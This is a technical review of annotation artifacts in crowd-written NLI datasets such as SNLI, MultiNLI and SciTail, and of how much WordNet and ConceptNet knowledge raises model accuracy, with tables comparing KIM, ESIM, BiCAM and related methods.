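Gururangan and colleagues took the short entailments as a sign that workers often deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. A model can use this pattern only if it is given both sentences, and relying on it would often be reasonable. For example, "a man in a red hat is running" entails "a man is running."

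### Each cue is rare

Most hypotheses contain none of the well-known cues. Román Jaimes's 15 top-ranked word pairs for contradiction occur 19,390 times in total, so they appear in at most about 3.5% of the roughly 550,000 training hypotheses.

Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes models on SNLI hypotheses and varied how many of the most informative words the models could use. A model limited to ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label, while one with the full vocabulary got 64% right. Most of that accuracy must therefore come from many cues that each appear in few sentences. Gururangan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion because even the strongest cue words were infrequent, and they inferred that workers used many different strategies.

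Very common words are cues too. Nguyen tested the most common main subjects and main verbs in SNLI's training hypotheses and found that none were evenly spread across the labels. When the main verb is "sitting", the hypothesis is a contradiction 54.5% of the time and neutral only 16.2% of the time. When the subject is "people", it is an entailment 41.9% of the time. But with half a million sentences, even a trivial imbalance is statistically significant. The imbalance for "man" barely helps in guessing a label, since 35.1% of hypotheses with that subject are contradictions, compared with 33.4% of the whole dataset.

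### Shortcuts and logic

Gururangan and colleagues proposed that workers adopted strategies for writing hypotheses quickly. They inferred this only from the finished sentences, but it fits how the job worked. SNLI's workers wrote about 230 hypotheses each on average. A sentence such as "Nobody is outside" or "The man is sleeping" contradicts hundreds of captions, so a worker could reuse it with small changes.

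Some of the patterns would appear even if every worker took great care. In the Stanford lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts points out that general claims are more likely to be the hypotheses in entailment pairs, and that specific claims are more likely to lead to contradiction. A general claim is true in more situations, so it is more likely to follow from any given premise. For example, "An animal is outside" is more likely to be true of an unseen photo than "A spaniel is on the beach."

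Logic explains why general words go with entailment, but not why workers chose "outdoors" so often. The example of the two dogs in SNLI's instructions may have more to do with that. Its true caption, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the strongest entailment cues and leaves out the number of dogs. The possible caption adds a purpose, and the false one puts the dogs on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues thought this example had probably primed the workers. Consistent with that, 81% of the hypotheses with "couch" in Proebsting and Poliak's sample are contradictions, but a couch is also an obvious way to contradict an outdoor scene.

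Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording in the instructions' examples. On average, 73% of the examples used it, as did about 61% of what the workers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, as did almost 60% of the workers' questions.

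These figures could mean only that the examples represented the task well. Parmar and colleagues therefore compared questions that workers wrote with and without examples for two of the datasets. The dominant wording was much less common when workers saw no examples. This is better evidence that examples influence workers' wording than the resemblance between SNLI's example and its cues, but none of the 14 datasets is an NLI dataset. SNLI's example also can't explain every cue, because it contains no negation, which is among the strongest.

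### When language models do the writing

Language models offer another way to separate the effects of the task from those of the workers, since a model doesn't save time by reusing a stock sentence. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI instructions, with small changes to the output format, and had them write hypotheses for SNLI premises. Their hypotheses contained even more cues than those people wrote. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's.

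Many of the cues in GPT-4's hypotheses were of the same kinds as those in human-written ones. Entailed hypotheses used words such as "person" and "activity", neutral ones added intentions or relationships, and contradictions used negation or an incompatible activity. The activity GPT-4 used most often was swimming, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it wrote. A Naive Bayes model trained on human-written hypotheses correctly labeled 82% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 64% of other human-written ones.

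The models also seem to have copied from the instructions. In Mistral's data, "There" occurs 16,707 times, and 99% of those uses are in entailments, like "There are animals outdoors" in the instructions' example. Because the models left cues similar to the crowd workers', worker laziness can't be the whole explanation. The task and its instructions probably account for much of the pattern. The comparison is imperfect, because language models learn from human writing and may have seen SNLI in training. But their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises and labels, so they were not just reproducing the dataset.

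### Individual habits

Cues could also come from a few prolific workers with distinctive styles. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined this in MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets. In their MultiNLI data, 380 workers wrote 402,517 pairs, and the most productive worker wrote nearly 39,000 of them (9.6%). If such a worker tends to use certain phrases for one label, a model can learn the habit and use it to score higher at test time.

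When Geva and colleagues added the writer's identity to BERT's input for each MultiNLI pair, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%, so the writer's identity carries some information about the label. But other tests suggested that individual style matters much less in MultiNLI than in the question-answering datasets. BERT's F1 scores for recognizing MultiNLI's five most productive workers from their writing were below 0.5, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA.

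Geva and colleagues also tested BERT on examples from one worker at a time, leaving that worker's examples out of training. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy fell for two of the five most productive MultiNLI workers and rose for the other three. Some workers may write harder examples, so the researchers then moved up to 30% of the unseen worker's examples into the training set, which should have helped if the problem was an unfamiliar style. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the question-answering datasets but changed little on MultiNLI.

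MultiNLI's cues therefore seem to be mostly habits that many workers share, while SNLI may have more that come from individual workers. Few people would naturally call someone a "tall human", yet the phrase appears 587 times in SNLI, always with the neutral label, which suggests that one worker or a few used it as a formula.

### Stereotypes

Workers who had to invent details also drew on stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly words in SNLI's hypotheses were associated with words in the premises, rather than with labels. In neutral pairs, "gossip" and "husbands" were among the words most associated with premises about women, and "engineers" and "supervisors" with premises about men. Some hypotheses were openly hateful. For a premise describing Muslim worshipers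 marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote the neutral hypothesis that they were terrorists.

Rudinger and colleagues distinguish bias in the original captions from bias that workers introduced when they wrote hypotheses. Their examples are of the second type, because the stereotype appears only in the hypothesis. Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in neutral pairs. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this is because workers have the most freedom when writing a sentence that "might be true", and stereotypes are an easy source of plausible guesses. For contradictions, workers often just replaced a race or nationality mentioned in the premise with a different one.

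These associations also show workers filling gaps with whatever came to mind first. They are not necessarily label cues, since the same stereotype could appear under any label.

### Is negation really an artifact?

Calling all of these patterns artifacts may seem unfair to the workers. Potts, one of SNLI's creators, describes negation as "our best way of establishing relevant contradictions". For example, someone denying that a boy is in a pool will naturally say that nobody is in it. If contradictions normally contain negation, a model that learns this pattern has learned something true about language.

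Potts nevertheless counts negation as an artifact. He defines an artifact as any bias in a dataset that would leave a system open to adversarial attack (test examples chosen to make it fail), even if the bias has a good linguistic explanation. Negation qualifies if someone could build a dataset in which it appeared with the other labels without confusing people. This is clearly possible, since "Nobody is in the pool" follows from "The pool is empty", and readers would have no trouble with the pair. Román Jaimes did something similar on a small scale, using language models to edit premises until "nobody is" appeared equally often with entailment and contradiction.

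Gururangan and colleagues argue that the sample as a whole is skewed toward certain kinds of entailment, neutral and contradiction, even though cues don't make any particular example incorrect. If nearly all pairs containing "animal" are entailments, for instance, a model can usually label them correctly without knowing that a dog is an animal.

This reply doesn't settle what an unskewed sample would look like. Negation probably goes with contradiction in ordinary conversation too, so a perfectly even split would also be artificial. Still, it is hard to believe that any natural collection of sentences would use "nobody is" 1,784 times and contradict the premise every time.

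### Narrow wording

A dataset has narrow wording if its words, sentence patterns and topics vary so little that test pairs resemble training pairs. Narrow wording differs from cues because it needn't involve the labels. For example, "man is" occurs 56,721 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, or about once for every ten hypotheses. Only 36% of those uses are in contradictions, barely more than the third expected by chance, so the phrase is little help in predicting whether a hypothesis is a contradiction. But training on SNLI still exposes a model to many sentences built around it.

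Much of the narrowness comes from the photos. Flickr30k has about five captions per photo, and Bowman and colleagues describe them as relatively literal descriptions of a scene. SNLI has about 190,000 sets of three hypotheses but only about 160,000 Flickr30k captions, so workers must have written for some captions more than once. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption in only one of the training, development and test sets so that no test premise appears in training, but workers could still write the same stock hypothesis for captions in different sets.

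SNLI's vocabulary is small for the amount of text. Its 570,152 pairs have 37,026 distinct words in a total of nearly 13 million words and punctuation marks. SciTail has only about a twentieth as many pairs, but its premises alone have 23,968 distinct words. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because new words become rarer as any collection of text grows. SciTail's hypotheses are also narrow, with only 4,010 distinct words. They come from 1,834 questions, each paired with about 15 premises on average, but no question appears in both the training and test sets.

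Gajbhiye and colleagues, in their argument about SNLI, cite sentence lengths from Khot and colleagues, who counted the words in each sentence after removing very common ones such as "the" and "is". Khot and colleagues also measured the share of the remaining hypothesis words that occurred in the premise. They compared SNLI and SciTail with SICK and with RTE-6, one of the older challenge sets, but did not report figures for contradictions.

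| Dataset | Label | Words in premise | Words in hypothesis | Hypothesis words also in premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 7.35 | 3.61 | 65 |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.35 | 4.45 | 45 |
| SciTail | Entailment | 10.79 | 6.69 | 67 |
| SciTail | Neutral | 10.28 | 7.01 | 48 |
| SICK | Entailment | 5.09 | 4.58 | 79 |
| SICK | Neutral | 5.04 | 5.07 | 43 |
| RTE-6 | Entailment | 17.96 | 5.60 | 53 |
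| RTE-6 | Neutral | 15.41 | 7.19 | 23 |

An entailed SNLI hypothesis has fewer than four such words on average, a little over half as many as one in SciTail. Programs look up facts by matching words, so a shorter sentence gives them fewer chances to find a relevant one. SNLI's small vocabulary and constant repetition of phrases like "man is" are evidence that its wording is narrow. The averages aren't, because they measure only length. About the same number of hypothesis words also appear in the premise in SNLI and SciTail, so word overlap can't explain any difference in how much external knowledge helps on them.

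## How is external knowledge added to a model, and how much did it raise scores on crowd-written data?

Before a neural network can use a fact from WordNet or ConceptNet, researchers must convert it into numbers or into text that the network can read. They have tried both on SNLI and MultiNLI. In KIM (Knowledge-based Inference Model), Chen and colleagues used five numbers to describe the WordNet relations between each pair of words. In *Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems*, Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer (2017) turned ConceptNet's triples into short sentences. Both groups added their facts to ESIM, which makes their results easier to compare.

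### How ESIM compares two sentences

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced ESIM, which handles a pair in four steps.

The model first represents each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers. A BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence in both directions, then adjusts each word's vector to its context. The resulting vector is aᵢ for the i-th word of the premise and bⱼ for the j-th word of the hypothesis.

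Next comes alignment. ESIM scores every premise word against every hypothesis word by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, written aᵢ · bⱼ. It converts the scores for premise word i into weights that sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

The weighted average of the hypothesis vectors, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ bⱼ, then represents whatever in the hypothesis corresponds to word i.

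In the comparison step, ESIM puts aᵢ, cᵢ, their difference and their entry-by-entry product side by side. A second BiLSTM processes these comparisons in order, and the network takes the average and the maximum of its outputs over all the words. A classifier predicts the label from these pooled values. ESIM also does all of this in the other direction, from hypothesis to premise.

For "A lady standing in a wheat field" and "A person standing in a corn field", ESIM would probably align "wheat" with "corn" without external knowledge. Comparing the two words is harder because ESIM starts from pretrained word vectors, which reflect the contexts that words appear in. Wheat and corn appear in similar contexts, but so do synonyms, so similar vectors don't distinguish words that mean the same thing from words that exclude each other.

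### Five numbers for each word pair

KIM supplies the missing information as a vector rᵢⱼ for each pair of words, with one entry for each of five WordNet relations:

| Relation | Value (otherwise 0) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 1 if the words are synonyms | felicitous, good: 1 |
| Antonymy | 1 if the words are opposites | wet, dry: 1 |
| Hypernymy | 1 − n/8 if the second word is a more general term, n links above the first | dog, carnivore: 0.75 |
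| Hyponymy | The same, with the words in the opposite order | canid, dog: 0.875 |
| Co-hyponymy | 1 if the words share a more general term but aren't synonyms | dog, wolf: 1 |

The vector for wheat and corn is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) because both are kinds of cereal. The hypernymy entry for lady and person is positive. Co-hyponymy is by far the most common of the five relations, with about 3.7 million word pairs, and WordNet lists 6,617 pairs of antonyms.

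The network has to learn from the training pairs that sister terms in matching positions usually contradict each other, because the vector doesn't mark wheat and corn as a contradiction. If it learns this from dogs and wolves, it can apply the pattern to wheat and corn, even if those two words never occur together in the training data.

KIM uses the vector in three places, starting with alignment. If WordNet relates two words in any of the five ways, KIM adds a constant λ to their score:

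score(i, j) = aᵢ · bⱼ + λ

Since the weights are exponentials, this multiplies the unnormalized weight of a related word by exp(λ). If "wheat" scored equally with all seven words of the hypothesis and WordNet related it only to "corn", then "corn" would get a seventh of the weight (14%) without λ, 55% with λ = 2, and practically all of it with λ = 20.

In the comparison step, KIM averages the relation vectors with the same weights and adds the result, kᵢ, to what ESIM already compares:

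kᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

mᵢ = G(aᵢ ; cᵢ ; aᵢ − cᵢ ; aᵢ ∘ cᵢ ; kᵢ)

The symbol ∘ is the entry-by-entry product, and G is a small network that compresses the list and also passes kᵢ through unchanged. If "wheat" puts 55% of its weight on "corn" and the rest on unrelated words, its kᵢ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.55). The second BiLSTM now receives a direct sign that "wheat" is aligned with a sister term and "lady" with a more general one.

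The last change is to the pooling. Besides the average and the maximum, KIM computes a weighted average in which word i has the weight

exp(H(kᵢ)) / Σₗ exp(H(kₗ))

where H is another small network. This lets words with an informative WordNet relation count for more in the final decision. In the example, "wheat" should outweigh "standing", which is the same in both sentences and does nothing to separate the labels.

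### What WordNet added

On SNLI, KIM raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.6%, or roughly 60 more correct answers on a test set of about 10,000 pairs. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.2% on the matched test set and from 75.8% to 76.4% on the mismatched one. Chen and colleagues found the gains statistically significant. But the ESIM paper had already reported the same 88.6% on SNLI by averaging ESIM's predictions with those of a second network that read the grammatical structure of the sentences. Other kinds of improvement to a good model could therefore produce a gain of about this size.

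Chen and colleagues saw no further gain when they used 15 WordNet relations instead of five, adding links such as part and member. They also saw no further gain from relation vectors that a separate program had learned from WordNet's graph.

A dictionary should help with some of the pairs that KIM corrected. ESIM labeled "a girl cooking pancakes" as entailed by "a girl flipping an omelet", and KIM changed the label to contradiction. KIM also labeled "floats" as entailed by "boogie boards", where ESIM had predicted a contradiction.

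The results by type of inference are less convincing. Chen and colleagues scored ESIM and KIM on two samples of MultiNLI pairs that the dataset's creators had sorted by type. They highlight antonyms in the mismatched sample, where accuracy rose from 70% with ESIM to 75% with KIM. That difference could be a single pair, since 14 and 15 correct answers out of 20 would give those figures. On paraphrases in the matched sample, KIM did worse than ESIM, at 72% compared with 84%.

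KIM did learn to use the relations, since it scored 83.5% on a separate test of word relations, compared with 65.6% for ESIM. That ability raised its scores on the ordinary test sets by about half a point.

### Facts as sentences

The five numbers work only for relations chosen in advance. Weissenborn and colleagues wanted to use any knowledge that can be written down, so they gave the network that knowledge as text. In their example, King Farouk signs his resignation in the premise, and the hypothesis is "King Farouk signed his abdication". Simple rules can turn the triple (abdication, IsA, resignation) into the sentence "Abdication is a resignation".

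To find facts for a pair, their program retrieves every ConceptNet triple that has its head in one sentence and its tail in the other. It ranks the triples by

1 / (number of triples with the same head × number of triples with the same tail)

and keeps the top 20. A triple whose head occurs in 10 triples and whose tail occurs in 100 scores 1/1,000, so the ranking favors facts about words that ConceptNet mentions rarely. The retrieval finds only direct links. It would miss the fact that wheat and corn are both cereals, unless ConceptNet also had a triple joining the two words themselves.

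The network reads in stages, first the premise, then the hypothesis, then the facts. At each stage, a BiLSTM produces a new vector for every word in context. If a word occurs several times, in any grammatical form, the network takes the maximum of each entry over all the occurrences. It then blends the result with the word's previous vector:

new vector = u ∘ previous vector + (1 − u) ∘ vector from reading

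The network computes u, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, separately for each word, so it can revise some words' vectors heavily and leave others almost unchanged. After reading the facts, it passes the revised vectors to an ordinary NLI model, which processes the premise and hypothesis from the beginning.

This means that the NLI model benefits from an extra reading of both sentences even when there are no facts. A word that occurs in both sentences has already collected information from each of them. Weissenborn and colleagues therefore tested each model in three versions: as it was, with rereading only, and with rereading and facts. They used ESIM and a simpler model based on a single BiLSTM. These are the accuracies on the development sets, which researchers use for tuning:

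| Model | Version | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI, matched (%) | MultiNLI, mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Original | 84.4 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| BiLSTM | Rereading | 86.1 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| BiLSTM | Rereading and facts | 86.5 | 76.8 | 77.5 |
| ESIM | Original | 88.2 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ESIM | Rereading | 88.0 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| ESIM | Rereading and facts | 87.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

The BiLSTM improved by 6.8 points on matched MultiNLI, but 5.3 of those points came from rereading and only 1.5 from ConceptNet. Without the middle version as a control, the whole improvement would have looked like a benefit of external knowledge.

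Adding the facts to ESIM raised accuracy by a point on matched MultiNLI and 0.4 on mismatched, but lowered it by 0.2 on SNLI. Differences this small are hard to trust because Weissenborn and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each model, each from a different random starting point, and the runs varied by up to almost a point. They gave test scores only for ESIM with facts (87.3% on SNLI, 78.2% and 77.0% on MultiNLI), so the gain from knowledge is known only for the development sets.

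### Changing the facts at test time

A small gain could mean that the model ignores the facts. To check, Weissenborn and colleagues swapped the words "synonym" and "antonym" in the facts given to the trained models. Accuracy fell by about 10% on the MultiNLI pairs that had a fact of either type.

In one of these pairs, the premise mentions the net cost of operations and the hypothesis is "The gross cost." The model answered contradiction when given the fact that gross is an antonym of net, but entailment when told it is a synonym. Its answer changed in the same way for midterm and final exams. The models were using what the facts meant, not just treating them as a sign that two words were related.

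Removing all the facts at test time lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.7 to 3.9 points, much more than the facts had added. A model trained with facts apparently comes to depend on them for what it would otherwise have learned from the training pairs. Removing facts from a trained model therefore overstates how much they contributed, and a fair comparison needs a second model trained without them.

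The researchers also removed one type of fact at a time. Removing the vague relation "related to" lowered the overall score most, probably because the relation is so common and helps the network connect the two sentences. When they counted only the pairs that had the removed type of fact, removing antonyms had the largest effect. This fits the wheat and corn problem, since word vectors learned from context are bad at telling opposites from synonyms.

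### With less training data

The gains were much larger when the models had less training data. With 0.8% of SNLI's training set, about 4,000 pairs, ESIM scored 62.4% and KIM scored 72.6%. Chen and colleagues also tested the three uses of WordNet separately. Accuracy was 70.3% with WordNet only in the comparison step, 66.6% with it only in alignment, and 63.4% with it only in pooling.

With 4% or more of the data, adding knowledge gave a significant gain only at the comparison step. The best value of λ also shrank as the data grew, from 20 with 0.8% of the data to 0.2 with all of it. In the seven-word example, a λ of 20 gives "corn" nearly all the weight when aligning "wheat", while 0.2 raises its weight only from 14% to 17%. With half a million training pairs, the network could learn to align words without external knowledge.

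Chen and colleagues also varied the share of WordNet's relations that the model could use in the comparison step. Accuracy rose with more relations, and when the model was trained on 0.8% of the data, the gain became large once it could use more than half of the relations. This is good evidence that the relations themselves raised accuracy, because the extra parts of the network were the same each time.

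Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, found a similar pattern with ConceptNet. They added a rule to a version of the Decomposable Attention Model that two words should be aligned if ConceptNet relates them. In practice, the rule adds a constant to the alignment score, almost exactly as KIM does with λ. With 1% of SNLI's training data, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.9%, averaged over three runs. This 3.7-point gain is close to the 4.2 points that KIM gained from alignment alone with slightly less data.

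The rule doesn't distinguish between types of relation, so it treats synonyms and mutually exclusive words alike. That may be why KIM gained much more overall. Most of its improvement came from the comparison step, where the network receives the type of relation.

In Li and Srikumar's experiments, doubling the training data from 1% to 2% of SNLI, without external knowledge, raised accuracy to 66.5%. Adding ConceptNet therefore improved accuracy less than adding about 5,500 labeled pairs did. ConceptNet can still reduce the number of labels needed, which matters when labels are expensive, but the reduction is small compared with the size of SNLI.

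Knowledge can also be added to the training data without changing the network. In *AdvEntuRe*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) noticed that SNLI contains the inference from "two men" to "people" but not from "two dogs" to "animals", which is easy to find in WordNet. They generated new training pairs by replacing words. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" gives a sentence the original entails, and replacing a word with its antonym gives a contradiction.

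They also chained the results. If "a man is playing soccer" entails "a man is playing a game", and that entails "a person is playing a game", then the first sentence entails the last. Their replacements came from WordNet, the paraphrase collection PPDB, and patterns from the SICK dataset. They also wrote one rule, which negates a sentence by inserting "not".

With 1% of SNLI, the generated pairs raised the Decomposable Attention Model's accuracy from 57.7% to 60.5%. With all of SNLI, accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.4%. With 5%, WordNet alone added 2.3 points and PPDB alone added 3.6. Kang and colleagues suggest that PPDB did best because most SNLI entailments are minor rewrites of the premise, the kind a paraphrase collection contains.

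They also tried building the knowledge into the word vectors by moving related words closer together before training. This lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.4 to 1.6 points at every training set size.

These are the three methods' gains from external knowledge on SNLI, in percentage points. KIM's figure in the 1% column comes from 0.8% of the data.

| Method | 1% of training data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
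| WordNet relations (KIM) | +10.2 | not reported | +0.6 |
| ConceptNet alignment rule | +3.7 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Generated training pairs | +2.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 |

External knowledge appears to help more in *Learning beyond datasets* (2018), where an LSTM given facts from WordNet's graph and trained on 70% of SNLI outperformed a plain LSTM trained on all of it. But a plain LSTM is a much weaker baseline than ESIM, and weaker models have more room to improve.

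### Poorer word vectors

Pretrained word vectors are another possible source of the same knowledge. Weissenborn and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI by reducing the size of the vectors and the training set together. In the smallest setup, they gave ESIM 1,000 training pairs and a single number for each word. They again measured the effect of rereading separately from the effect of adding facts. The accuracies are for the two development sets combined, and the gains are in percentage points.

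| Training pairs | Numbers per word | ESIM (%) | Gain from rereading | Further gain from facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 44.3 | +7.5 | +0.6 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 50.0 | +5.8 | +2.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 55.5 | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 61.9 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 68.1 | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| All | 300 | 76.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

Facts helped most in the middle of the range, but the gain was still far below KIM's 10 points. At the low end, the network may have had too little data to learn to interpret sentences such as "Abdication is a resignation". KIM avoided this problem because its relations were already labeled and its word vectors were intact. The datasets also differ, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. In both, though, the facts added less than a point when the model had all the training data and full word vectors.

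Bahdanau, Bosc and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compute Word Embeddings On the Fly*, trained a version of ESIM without pretrained vectors. They started with no information about any word, then gave the network the definitions in WordNet. The network averaged the vectors of the words in a definition and added the result to the vector of the word being defined. A word too rare to have its own vector could still get one from its definition.

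The definitions raised test accuracy by about 1.6 points on SNLI, 2.9 on matched MultiNLI and 2.1 on mismatched MultiNLI, averaged over three runs. They helped most with sentences containing rare words. Pretrained vectors, computed from 840 billion words of ordinary text, raised accuracy more than twice as much without the definitions, by 3.6, 6.0 and 5.4 points. Bahdanau and colleagues did not report how much the definitions would help a model that already had those vectors, as ESIM normally does.

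### A test from 2026

The finding on SNLI has held up with a much newer model. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) converted both sentences of each SNLI pair into triples that use ConceptNet's relations, then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to pick the label from the triples alone. The model also received up to 80 facts from ConceptNet, including two-step links, which could connect wheat to corn through cereal.

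Boufouss and colleagues give an example in which the premise describes two young girls playing soccer in a park, and the hypothesis is "The children are outdoors." Neither "child" nor "outdoors" appears in the triples for the premise. ConceptNet supplies the links that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors, and they write that the entailment can't be derived without these links.

Yet leaving out the ConceptNet facts did not lower accuracy, which was 89.2% with them and 89.5% without. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the full system ranged from 89.2% to 90.4%, so the difference is noise. The model must usually have managed without the missing links, perhaps because it had learned from its original training text that girls are children. Boufouss and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on a harder dataset.

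### Does MultiNLI gain more than SNLI?

The table lists the gains from external knowledge when models are trained on all the training data. For the ConceptNet sentences, "without" refers to a model that uses rereading but no facts, and the scores are from development sets. All other scores are from test sets.

| Knowledge | Model | Dataset | Without (%) | With (%) | Knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
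| WordNet relations (KIM) | ESIM | SNLI | 88.0 | 88.6 | +0.6 |
| WordNet relations (KIM) | ESIM | MultiNLI, matched | 76.8 | 77.2 | +0.4 |
| WordNet relations (KIM) | ESIM | MultiNLI, mismatched | 75.8 | 76.4 | +0.6 |
| ConceptNet sentences | ESIM | SNLI | 88.0 | 87.8 | −0.2 |
| ConceptNet sentences | ESIM | MultiNLI, matched | 77.8 | 78.8 | +1.0 |
| ConceptNet sentences | ESIM | MultiNLI, mismatched | 78.4 | 78.8 | +0.4 |
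| ConceptNet sentences | BiLSTM | SNLI | 86.1 | 86.5 | +0.4 |
| ConceptNet sentences | BiLSTM | MultiNLI, matched | 75.3 | 76.8 | +1.5 |
| ConceptNet sentences | BiLSTM | MultiNLI, mismatched | 76.3 | 77.5 | +1.2 |
| WordNet definitions | ESIM, no pretrained vectors | SNLI | 82.8 | 84.4 | +1.6 |
| WordNet definitions | ESIM, no pretrained vectors | MultiNLI, matched | 68.6 | 71.5 | +2.9 |
| WordNet definitions | ESIM, no pretrained vectors | MultiNLI, mismatched | 68.6 | 70.7 | +2.1 |
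| ConceptNet alignment rule | Decomposable attention | SNLI | 87.1 | 86.9 | −0.2 |
| Generated training pairs | Decomposable attention | SNLI | 84.5 | 84.4 | −0.1 |
| ConceptNet triples | Qwen3.5-0.8B | SNLI | 89.5 | 89.2 | −0.3 |

No model with pretrained word vectors gained more than 1.5 points, and on SNLI none gained more than 0.6.

It is less clear which of the two datasets benefits more from external knowledge. If cues keep the gain small, the gain should be larger on MultiNLI, because its cues are weaker.

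The results for both of Weissenborn and colleagues' models fit that expectation, but KIM's don't. KIM gained about as much on SNLI as on MultiNLI, and adding WordNet removed a larger share of ESIM's errors on SNLI (5%) than on MultiNLI (about 2%).

Adding definitions removed about 9% of the model's errors on both SNLI and matched MultiNLI, and 7% on mismatched MultiNLI, so by this measure MultiNLI did not benefit more. The definitions did add more points on MultiNLI, which seems to support Weissenborn and colleagues, but the model also made almost twice as many errors there without them.

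The results may disagree because the studies used different knowledge. KIM's list of sister terms suits SNLI, where replacing a word with a mutually exclusive one makes a contradiction. The ConceptNet retrieval finds sister terms only if a triple links them directly. None of these studies tested that explanation, and with ESIM the differences between the datasets are about as large as the variation between training runs.

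## Does knowledge help more on SciTail, whose sentences crowd workers did not write?

If SNLI's narrow wording keeps the gain from external knowledge small, the same method should gain more on SciTail, which pairs quiz facts with sentences from the web. Published results seem to support this. BiCAM, Gajbhiye and colleagues' 2020 method, added at most 0.8 points on SNLI but up to 8.0 on SciTail.

The explanation is older than those results. In *Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Neural Entailment via Symbolic Models*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) tested their system, NSnet, mainly on SciTail. They wrote that the other large crowd-sourced datasets had "limited linguistic variation", which limited what external knowledge could add. They gave this as a reason for their choice of dataset and did not test it by running NSnet on SNLI. In support, they cited Gururangan and colleagues, who mostly measured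 cues rather than linguistic variation.

### Two ways to use triples

BiCAM adds a second network alongside an existing NLI model, either ESIM or the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM). BiCAM takes its facts from ConceptNet or Aristo Tuple, a graph of about 294,000 simple science facts. After dropping very common words, it collects the triples that link two words in the same sentence or one word from each sentence. It keeps only one "related to" triple, chosen at random. If it finds no triples, it picks a random word and takes a triple that gives a synonym, an antonym or something the word entails.

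In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a white horse pulling a cart while a man watches, and the hypothesis is "An animal is walking outside." BiCAM retrieves (horse, IsA, animal) and (horse, AtLocation, outside), which are clearly relevant. It also retrieves (animal, Antonym, man), which isn't.

BiCAM represents every head, relation and tail as a vector of d numbers. It combines the head h and the tail t into a new vector, whose i-th entry is

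[h ⋆ t]ᵢ = Σₖ hₖ × t₍ₖ₊ᵢ₎ mod d

and multiplies the result by the relation's vector r to get a score, r · (h ⋆ t). Training pushes the scores of real triples above those of triples with a random tail. The vectors were not very good at this. They distinguished true triples from false ones 64.0% of the time for SNLI's ConceptNet triples, 62.8% for SciTail's, and 69.4% for SciTail's Aristo triples.

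Another small network reads the vectors one triple at a time and summarizes them as a single knowledge vector q for each sentence. BiCAM then fuses q with the NLI model's own sentence vector p:

z = SumPool(Up ∘ Vq)

U and V are learned matrices that bring the two vectors to the same length, ∘ multiplies them entry by entry, and SumPool sums small groups of neighboring entries. Because of the multiplication, the effect of a fact depends on the sentence. The final classifier receives z along with the original sentence vectors.

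ExBERT (Gajbhiye and colleagues, 2021) builds on BERT and selects facts by similarity of meaning. It collects every triple whose head contains a word from the input sentence and rewrites each as a short sentence, such as "public speaking is a speaking". BERT turns these facts and the input sentence into vectors. ExBERT averages the vectors of every two, three and four neighboring words, and of the whole input sentence, and keeps the fact most similar to each average. It selects facts separately for the premise and the hypothesis, so a fact needn't connect the two.

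Each word in the pair then takes a weighted average of the facts, with more weight on the relevant ones. ExBERT mixes this with a weighted average of the pair's own words:

mixture = A × (average of the facts) + (1 − A) × (average of the pair's words)

The network learns A and adds the mixture to the word's vector. ExBERT therefore has layers that plain BERT lacks, and some of them don't involve the facts.

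| Model | Knowledge | Dataset | Without (%) | With (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM with DAM | ConceptNet | SNLI | 86.3 | 86.7 | +0.4 |
| BiCAM with ESIM | ConceptNet | SNLI | 88.0 | 88.8 | +0.8 |
| BiCAM with DAM | ConceptNet | SciTail | 72.3 | 76.8 | +4.5 |
| BiCAM with DAM | Aristo Tuple | SciTail | 72.3 | 77.3 | +5.0 |
| BiCAM with ESIM | ConceptNet | SciTail | 70.6 | 77.6 | +7.0 |
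| BiCAM with ESIM | Aristo Tuple | SciTail | 70.6 | 78.6 | +8.0 |
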